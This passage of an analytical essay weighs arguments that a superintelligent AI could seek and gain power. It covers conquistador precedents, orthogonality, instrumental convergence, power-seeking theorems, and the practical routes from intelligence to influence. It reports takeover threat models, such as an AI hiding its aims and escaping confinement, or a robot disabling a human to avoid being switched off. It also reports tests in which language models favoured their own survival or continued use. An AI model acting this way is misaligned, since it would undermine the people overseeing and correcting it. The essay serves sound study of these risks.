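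Bostrom's version already allows for culture. In his preface, he writes that a modest advantage in general intelligence led humans to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and that this advantage compounded over generations. The evidence from Boyd and others therefore counts mainly against the shortened version of his argument, that humans rule because they are smarter.

Including culture weakens the argument, though. A lone human in a forest does not dominate the gorillas there. If human intelligence gave people power only through large populations over tens of thousands of years, human dominance over gorillas is weak evidence of what one very intelligent machine could do in a month.

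### Machines that can copy each other

AI systems might not need tens of thousands of years, because they are unusually well suited to accumulating knowledge. A person spends about two decades learning a small part of what other people know, and whatever they haven't passed on is lost when they die. A trained AI model starts with knowledge of much of what people have written down, and because it is a file, its developers can copy it exactly and run many copies at once. If one copy works out how to build a kayak, it can pass the method on to all the others, or developers can train them on what it learned. An epidemic would not wipe out that knowledge as long as someone kept a backup.

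Grace accepts much of this, though she criticizes the argument. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, which might put them in a stronger position than the simple story about intelligence implies. But she notes that some knowledge exists only in habits, personal instruction or the layout of a factory, so a machine that had read everything on the internet would still lack it.

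She also warns against comparing a machine with a person when the task needs a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. A machine somewhat smarter than von Neumann shouldn't be able to build better weapons alone either, because it would have to match the whole project.

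A million cooperating copies of a machine might match humanity's collective power, but the danger would then come from their numbers, speed and perfect memory rather than from superior intelligence. A million machines no brighter than an average engineer could be more dangerous than one machine brighter than anyone, and numbers have always been an advantage for armies. The copies would also need computers, which people own at the start. Grace points out that much of a modern person's power comes from being able to hold a job, own property or vote, and people may decide not to let machines do these things.

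### Cortés and his allies

The conquest of Mexico seems to be a faster example than human evolution. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later his side captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that cases like this make a takeover by a small AI less implausible than people think. His other examples are Francisco Pizarro, who entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

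Kokotajlo argues that a machine could take over without godlike technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. The Spaniards had steel, horses and a few slow guns, but Aztec weapons could kill them and often did. He attributes the conquests to a moderate advantage in technology combined with cunning in strategy and diplomacy, and he thinks the cunning came from experience. Spain and Portugal had spent decades invading unfamiliar places, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans.

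Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the invader persuades people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a small force never has to defeat everyone at once.

Historians agree that allies were important but give them much more of the credit. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the historian Matthew Restall writes that during the siege Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers, most of whom were subjects of the Aztecs. He also denies that Spain had conquered Mexico by 1521. Two local city-states were then better placed to control the region than the thousand or so Spaniards, and the wars of invasion went on for another 26 years.

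The allies had their own reasons for fighting. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the people of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztec empire for decades and supplied tens of thousands of warriors, along with food, shelter and local knowledge. They expected the victors to collect taxes and leave them to run their own affairs, as powerful city-states in the region usually did, and had not met an empire that wanted to control everything directly.

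Smallpox also helped Cortés. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, traces its arrival to a Spanish expedition that landed in the spring of 1520. The disease reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven Cortés out of the city a few months earlier, after a reign of only 80 days. McCaa thinks the epidemic killed less than half the population, but a much larger share than smallpox killed in Europe. It also killed the rulers of several other towns, and Cortés wrote that local leaders asked him to choose their successors. A military history that McCaa quotes calls Cortés's victory "more political than military".

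Kokotajlo replied to critics that disease can't explain Portugal's success in Asia, where people already had the same diseases. He also argued that even if smallpox had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, Cortés would still have faced enormous odds. That calculation assumes that strength falls in proportion to population, but an army that has lost its king and many of its officers may be much weaker than another army of the same size. Choosing successful expeditions as cases also makes the conquerors look more capable than they were. When an audience member asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

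The history therefore supports part of his case. An outsider with few soldiers can gain a lot of power by taking sides in other people's conflicts, and the allies may realize too late how much they have helped the outsider gain. A machine that wanted power might likewise do better by recruiting people than by fighting them.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs can't show that the more intelligent side wins, and Kokotajlo doesn't say that the Spaniards were more intelligent. He suggests that intelligence might give an AI the advantage that experience gave Cortés, which the example would need to prove but doesn't.

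### Do cleverer people have more power?

If more intelligence brings more power among humans, that would be some reason to expect the pattern to continue above the human level. Grace doubts that intelligence brings people much power. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people who elect them. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

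Research on leadership also finds a positive but modest effect. In 2004, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. At 0.27, intelligence accounts for about 7% of the differences in leadership between people.

A very large gap in intelligence may even reduce influence. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that members of a group listen most to someone who is cleverer than they are but whom they can still understand. His model put the ideal gap at about 18 IQ points. In 2017, Simonton, John Antonakis and Robert House tested the idea on 379 managers, mostly in Europe. Colleagues' ratings of how well the managers led rose with IQ up to about 120 and fell above that.

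This finding would apply only loosely to a machine that had to win people over. The study measured what colleagues thought of managers, not what the managers achieved, and few people score far above 120. A machine could also use simpler words. If it kept losing followers because they couldn't understand it, it would be doing badly at one of its goals, which counts against its intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. Distrust is harder to overcome, since people may be wary of a plan they can't check, however clearly the machine explains it.

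Grace uses chess to answer the objection that people are too similar in intelligence for comparisons between them to reveal much. The best human players are about 2,000 points above the worst on the Elo rating scale, and she found estimates of 400 to 2,800 points for the gap between amateur play and random moves. Computers played at amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. The human range in chess is therefore wide, but chess is only one skill, so this is weak evidence about the range of general intelligence.

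Organisations are the nearest existing thing to a superhuman agent. A large company can do things that no individual could, and Grace argues that if being more capable than a person were enough to take control of the future, companies should already have done so. They cause real problems, but people keep them more or less in check. But companies consist of people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and a company run entirely by machines would lack that restraint.

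### What a single case can show

Humans are the only species whose intelligence has given it control over most others. Grace observes that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Among other animals, more intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance, so the argument holds only if something special happened in the human case. The best candidate is that humans became able to accumulate knowledge without limit.

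If that is right, the comparison with gorillas fails in an important respect. Humans have crossed that threshold and gorillas never have, so a superintelligent machine would face opponents who can write down what they learn about it, warn each other and build other machines to help them. Gorillas also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people get to make the first move with machines, which Bostrom himself calls an advantage. There could be another threshold above the human level, beyond which human science would look as limited as a chimpanzee's tool use does now, but the history of apes can't show whether one exists.

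Early humans were weaker than many of the animals they came to control. The gorilla example therefore refutes one common reason for feeling safe, which is that a machine without muscles or weapons couldn't threaten anyone who has them. But a single case isn't enough to estimate how likely a machine is to do the same, how long it would take, or how much more intelligent it would have to be.

The comparison also does not depend on a wish to dominate. People who cleared forest in the Virunga mountains mostly wanted farmland and firewood, and hardly any of them cared about ruling the gorillas.

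## Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

A machine that could outthink people might not want to rule them. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Facebook, believe that people who fear a takeover forget this.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thinks people confuse the two because humans have both. Natural selection is competitive, so human brains combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. A machine designed by engineers would not have evolved through that competition.

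LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), where they wrote that intelligence does not generate "the drive for domination, any more than horns do." They point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Females are presumably about as clever as males, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone.

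Their argument assumes that nothing like natural selection acts on AI. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that assumption. Companies do keep and copy the systems that sell and drop the rest. But this is closer to breeding dogs than to survival in the wild, and breeders have mostly made dogs tamer than wolves.

Most people who worry about a takeover agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. Bostrom made this part of his own case in a 2012 paper, where he called it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. A superintelligent machine could want to cure malaria or, in Bostrom's stock example, to make as many paper clips as possible. High intelligence therefore guarantees neither a desire to dominate people nor any concern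 for them.

The orthogonality thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not establish how likely engineers are to build a machine with bad goals, so anyone who expects them to has to argue for that separately.

Pinker thinks the paper-clip story refutes itself. He argues that people clever enough to build such a machine would surely test it before giving it control of the universe, and that a machine clever enough to turn all matter into paper clips would surely understand that nobody wanted this. His point about testing is reasonable, though it assumes that tests would reveal the problem. His point about understanding is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between intelligence and goals, because a machine could understand what its makers wanted without wanting it too.

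### Useful for almost any goal

The usual answer to Pinker and LeCun's objection is an older argument that philosophers now call instrumental convergence. It holds that an agent with almost any final goal would find certain means useful and so would tend to pursue them. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would develop some of the same drives, and Bostrom developed the idea in his 2012 paper. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists Bostrom's examples: staying in existence, keeping its current goals, improving its own thinking, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more computers and to remove anyone who threatened it.

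Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee in a 2019 public exchange with LeCun and Zador, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a human might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose that success is worth one point and that the human has a 1% chance of stopping the robot. The robot's expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. Nothing else counts in this toy problem, so the best plan includes pressing the button, even though the robot doesn't hate the human or want power.

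LeCun accepted the logic but thought it would matter only if engineers were foolish enough to leave out safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the toy problem, a penalty of 0.02 points for pressing the button would be enough to change the robot's choice. But the penalty covers only the button, so the robot might lock the human out of the kitchen instead. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such cases for engineers to cover them all.

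LeCun also said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Facebook did change the objective, which supports LeCun's view that people can correct such mistakes, but it is less clear whether they could do so in a machine that was good at resisting correction.

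LeCun also replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. An essay in Skeptic explains why a machine might not stop after completing a modest task. A machine that has to put one strawberry on a plate can always make a little more certain that the strawberry is there. If success is all that counts, taking over the world's computers to check for possible mistakes would rank above stopping. Programmers could tell the machine to stop at "good enough", but it might then build a second machine without that limit, because this would also be good enough.

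Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous for the robot, because they would retaliate, and that killing them is rarely the best solution. His objection holds for a robot people could easily defeat but is weaker for one they couldn't, although Zador thought such a robot would have plenty of other ways to stay switched on. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, thought the dispute was fundamentally about whether people could give machines the right goals. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not.

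### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle part of this argument with mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they consider every goal an agent might have, work out how well the agent could do from its present situation if it acted perfectly, and take the average. In symbols:

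$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the agent's situation. *R* represents a goal by giving each situation a reward, and *D* specifies how likely each goal is. *V\** is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. 𝔼 is the average over goals. Turner and colleagues subtract *R(s)* because the agent can't change the reward of its current situation, and the fraction at the front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

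In a small example, an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a choice of three. Whichever outcome the agent reaches, it stays there. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so each of the four outcomes gets an independent random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The average reward behind the left door is 1/2. Behind the right door, the agent can take the best of three. The chance that all three rewards are below some number *x* is *x*³, so the average best reward is

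$$\int_0^1 (1-x^3)\,dx = 1-\frac{1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}$$

The agent therefore has a power of 1/2 if it goes left and 3/4 if it goes right. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the right door, so going right is the best choice with probability 3/4. If the left door leads to shutdown, the agent has a reason to avoid it under three quarters of randomly chosen goals.

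The theorems don't depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and the highest reward ends up behind the right door in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if one choice leaves open a copy of everything another choice does, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

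More power is not always better for the agent, even in their model. In one case they describe, one route gives access to three outcomes and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct route is best for two thirds of random goals, because for those goals the first route is a detour.

### From most goals to actual machines

Turner and colleagues' proofs apply to agents that always act optimally, in a world with a finite number of situations that the agents can see in full. Trained systems rarely act optimally and usually see only part of their situation. The researchers acknowledge these limits and write that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They conjecture that such machines would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

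A bigger difficulty is that training does not choose goals by rearranging rewards at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but his upbringing made that unlikely, so he did not avoid it by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements in which he does something terrible, but hardly changes the chance that he will.

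Thorstad also describes an environment he calls Dreamland, in which engineers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. There the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. In the two-door example, putting a hundred such outcomes behind the left door would make going left the best choice for 100 out of 103 random goals, or about 97%. If the theorems predicted how real machines behave, engineers could make those machines safe by adding enough harmless states. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would instead treat all these states as much the same as shutdown, in which case the number of options would be a poor guide to what it will do.

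This is a strong objection to using the theorems as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the informal argument, because we can see without counting goals that the coffee robot has a reason to stay switched on.

Thorstad also answers the informal argument. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. To predict a catastrophe, a theorist has to show that machines would want enough power to disempower humanity and would care too little about the consequences to stop.

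Some evidence that machines can end up with the wrong goals comes from simple systems. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that systems trained on most areas of human knowledge would make such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows good moral understanding, but what a chatbot says about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a machine would act with real power.

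### Goals chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent with random desires. He uses standard decision theory to work out which choices the agent is more likely to make, and finds that it tends to prefer those that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. Preserving present desires is on Bostrom's list, though Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

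Gallow does not think a general drive for power follows from these tendencies. An agent that likes to keep its options open might even have a reason to leave people alone, because a world without them would have fewer agents to deal with. The tendencies can also conflict, for example when a gamble would open up many new choices. When a reader asked about a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea which tendency would prevail.

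His result depends on how he assigns desires. In his model, how much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other, even a very similar one. Real goals are rarely like this. An agent that wants paper clips will value a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. Resources may be useful for a larger share of goals that rank similar worlds similarly than of Gallow's random ones. He defended his method as the most natural and charitable way to interpret the claim, and asked critics which probabilities he should have used instead.

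Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is bound to be useful. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence raises a similar problem.

### When the prediction is informative

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim. He considers agents that maximise expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best average result according to their own values. He assumes only that every outcome is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, that no set of values is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

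In Tarsney's account, an agent's power depends on the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. An agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that offers everything another does and something extra. It is almost certain to prefer the position if the extra options extend its reach in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly might. Survival usually counts as a gain in power too, because a living agent can still choose to do nothing, but also has options that a dead one lacks.

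Real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and then the prediction can fail. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. The table shows the average result for two agents that rate every outcome as either 0 or 1.

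| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and likes the other nine | 1 | 11/12 |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes the other nine | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

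Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would be easier to achieve with that power, so an agent would have a reason to seek it unless the attempt had serious downsides or the agent was already likely to achieve its goals. But in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do.

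Seeking power also does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without depriving the others of that power. When people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power does limit another's.

Pinker and LeCun reject outright the idea that intelligence is dangerous by itself, and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it either. His argument also requires the machine to have goals that conflict with people's and an opportunity to gain a lot by acting on them. Intelligence matters in this argument because a more intelligent machine is more likely to recognize that power would help it. Intelligence might also help it get that power, but that is a separate question. A machine might become more useful as it became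 more intelligent whether its goals were harmless or harmful, though if they were harmful, this might last only until it had a chance to act on them.

### Signs in current models

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks AI systems already show a drive to survive. He described a test that Anthropic had reported for its Claude 4 models and concluded that AI systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the testers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They had also explained how it could copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he gave the argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

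The test fits his argument, since a model with an all-important goal treated survival as a means to it. But the instructions supplied the single-mindedness that Thorstad says theorists need to prove, so the test can't show how often a model would become single-minded without them. *Institutional AI* cites an earlier review that found many systems exploiting badly specified goals but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. It suggests that the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. The review predates the most capable agents of 2026, so its negative result may no longer hold.

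*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for a milder tendency. Models played either a system already in use or its possible replacement, and researchers varied how much better the replacement performed. When the replacement was only slightly better, models playing the existing system tended to favour keeping themselves. Most models playing the replacement favoured themselves as soon as they had any advantage. The bias shrank as the gap grew, and some models then accepted that the better system should take over.

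The researchers interpret this as an opportunistic form of instrumental convergence, but that explanation doesn't fit very well. A machine whose only goal was to get a job done should prefer a replacement that does it even slightly better. Preferring itself anyway looks more like ordinary favouritism, which a model could have learned from human writing, including stories about machines that fight to survive.

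## How thinking becomes physical effect, and where the gains level off

Even a machine with a strong reason to seek power can't get any just by thinking. It has to understand the world well enough to make a plan, and then carry the plan out. Suppose a program in a data centre wants more computing power. It may already know who rents out computers and what they charge, but to rent one it needs an internet connection, money and a company that will accept it as a customer.

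### The case for easy conversion

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligent machine might have: improving AI systems (including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He thinks a machine good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five. It might then hide its aims, talk or hack its way out of confinement, gather resources, and act openly only once people could no longer stop it.

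*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes routes to physical effect much like those in The Conversation's essay, through financial markets, mass persuasion and hacking. It adds current techniques, such as deepfakes and attacks on software flaws unknown to the software's makers.

In his 2007 essay "The Power of Intelligence", Yudkowsky answers the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun or for money by pointing out that both are products of human brains. He is right about guns, but each one depends on centuries of other people's work on metal and chemistry, and an unarmed genius who meets a gunman has no time to repeat that work. The fact that intelligence can eventually produce equipment doesn't settle how well it does against someone who already has it.

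Chess gives a rough measure of how much equipment intelligence can make up for. In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a newcomer called Mr. Assi beats every chess player he faces in a town, though he sometimes lets small children take a piece or two. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* imagines a superintelligence with only its king and pawns, which an ordinary person can beat. According to Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have been enough for the best humans to win again. After almost thirty years of progress, programs can give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns, which is less than the value of a knight.

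Outside chess, a clever player with few resources may be able to get more by trading on the stock market or persuading opponents to change sides, which the rules of chess don't allow.

### What each route needs

A machine without hands can ask people to act for it, but this works only if they listen and are able to do what it asks. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that extra intelligence helps much with persuasion, and suggest trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Persuasion works better when the persuader has something to trade, and most dog owners know to offer a piece of sausage for the bone.

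In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise earlier tests in which some people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Such tests reveal little about whether a machine could persuade someone to do something dangerous. But a machine might be able to get help without persuading anyone to act against their interests, as Cortés did when the Tlaxcalans joined him because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs.

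Money can buy help from people who would never be persuaded to give it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander writes that the founder of a start-up told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another founder told him that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders have good reason to talk about their winning streaks, and among many traders a few will be very lucky.

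A trader also needs an account, starting money and people to take the other side of the bet. Multiplying $2 million by the same factor again would give about $114 billion, which no prediction market could pay out.

Software is probably the fastest route, because a program can act on other computers without waiting for anybody. It needs network access, a weakness in the target and computers to run on. In September 2026, engineers at the AI companies Cognition and Anthropic used AI coding agents to break the public record for factoring an RSA number twice in 16 days. RSA is a widely used encryption method that is secure only as long as such numbers are hard to factor. According to PostQuantum.com, the agents adapted existing software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, so they still needed other people's chips. Defenders can use AI too, and Barak and Edelman expect it to help people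 build many more systems whose security they can prove mathematically.

In science, how much thinking alone can achieve depends on the field. A mathematician needs hardly anything except time to think, with no laboratory to build or patients to recruit, and a computer can check the result. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under given limits. One of the solutions passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

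In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most. Progress would be slower in particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. A better drug designer might pick more promising molecules and need fewer trials, but doctors would still have to wait months to see what the drug did to patients. Official procedures also take time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the main trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this was partly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

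Robots and factories need metal, electricity, repairs and usually permission. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through the same cycle, in which a better system produces better experience to learn from. AlphaZero took a few hours to surpass every human player, while the cars took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

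### Power from tools and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate and that power is what matters. Like Boyd and his co-authors, they trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains, and they count AI among the tools. A superhuman machine would therefore face people who use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would be meaningfully more capable than those people.

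Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a catastrophe would take two steps, with growing capability first giving AI systems more power and that power then leading to a loss of control. They think people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on preventing the first step, and so try to give powerful machines the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable machines from becoming powerful.

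They expect new technology to change the world slowly in any case. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. Some systems also do worse outside the laboratory. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its makers tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was no help.

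Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Henrich, makes a similar argument about politics. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he writes that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, not because his brain is the best in the world at getting results. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Patel thinks the many people like him in Britain helped it build an empire. He expects automated companies to outcompete others in the ordinary way, and does not expect a single AI to outthink everybody. One reader replied that thousands of copies of a machine could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill and work together on a single plan.

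Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that companies and governments change slowly, but slow institutions are also slow to notice a danger and respond to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to a world in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A machine that had to wait for people might be held back less than the people trying to regulate it.

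Narayanan and Kapoor admit an exception to the idea that people with AI can keep up with AI. In chess, a person with a program can hardly do better than let the program choose every move. They think few other important tasks are like this. If they are wrong, people would still officially be in charge but would be approving decisions they couldn't improve. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although rivalry between armed forces may be the strongest pressure to give machines power quickly.

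*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That seems logically right, because a slow start, which Narayanan and Kapoor predict, is also compatible with much faster change later.

### Why long plans go wrong

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking, marketing and parts of science. They doubt that it will have a large advantage in long-term strategy, which a takeover would require. They distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge, from long-term work, such as running a company for ten years. Engineers can test a design before building it, but nobody can tell whether a ten-year strategy is good until somebody has followed it.

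In one thought experiment, two firms compete. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is AI throughout. The AI chief executive might choose a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, looks terrible to anyone who can't follow millions of possible replies. This works in chess because the rules limit what can happen. In business, a supplier may go bankrupt or a rival may do something stupid, making most of those calculations useless.

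The mathematics of chaotic systems makes this more precise. In such a system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ₀, the error after time *t* is roughly

$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ (lambda) is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Setting δ(*t*) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

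$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate lengthens the useful forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, where λ is the exponential rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day and the gain is about 20 days. The table shows the gains for other improvements at the same rate of error growth.

| Improvement in the first measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
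|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 |

Each doubling of accuracy extends the forecast by the same two days, so the accuracy needed grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who made chaos famous, argued that errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones. If so, weather forecasts may be limited to about two weeks, however good the instruments are.

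Barak and Edelman claim that companies and countries become unpredictable in much the same way as chaotic systems, though not that they are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. As evidence that long-term decisions reward intelligence less, they cite test scores that Swedish men received on entering the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees scored about 0.85 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But people also choose careers for other reasons, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how much intelligence would help a chief executive.

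Barak and Edelman add that long-term planning is hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and gets a reward when it succeeds. If the reward comes only after 100 steps and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will reach the reward in 0.6% of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰). They wrote this in 2022, when the method had worked mainly in games. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the obstacle was smaller than it looked, at least for jobs that a computer can check. Running a company for ten years is still much harder to practise.

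Chaos limits forecasting much more than it limits planning, because a planner who can keep adjusting doesn't have to see far ahead. A captain can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage by changing course as the weather changes. Similarly, a machine that made slightly better decisions than its rivals every week could be far ahead of them after ten years without ever having a brilliant ten-year plan.

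Barak and Edelman's best reply is that a machine's human rivals would have AI too. People could use short-term AI systems to defend computers, check plans and watch for trouble, and a scheming machine would have to beat all of these defenses. The outcome would then depend less on strategic genius than on whether the defenders' AI is about as capable as the machine and whether they can trust it.

### Hurricanes and elections

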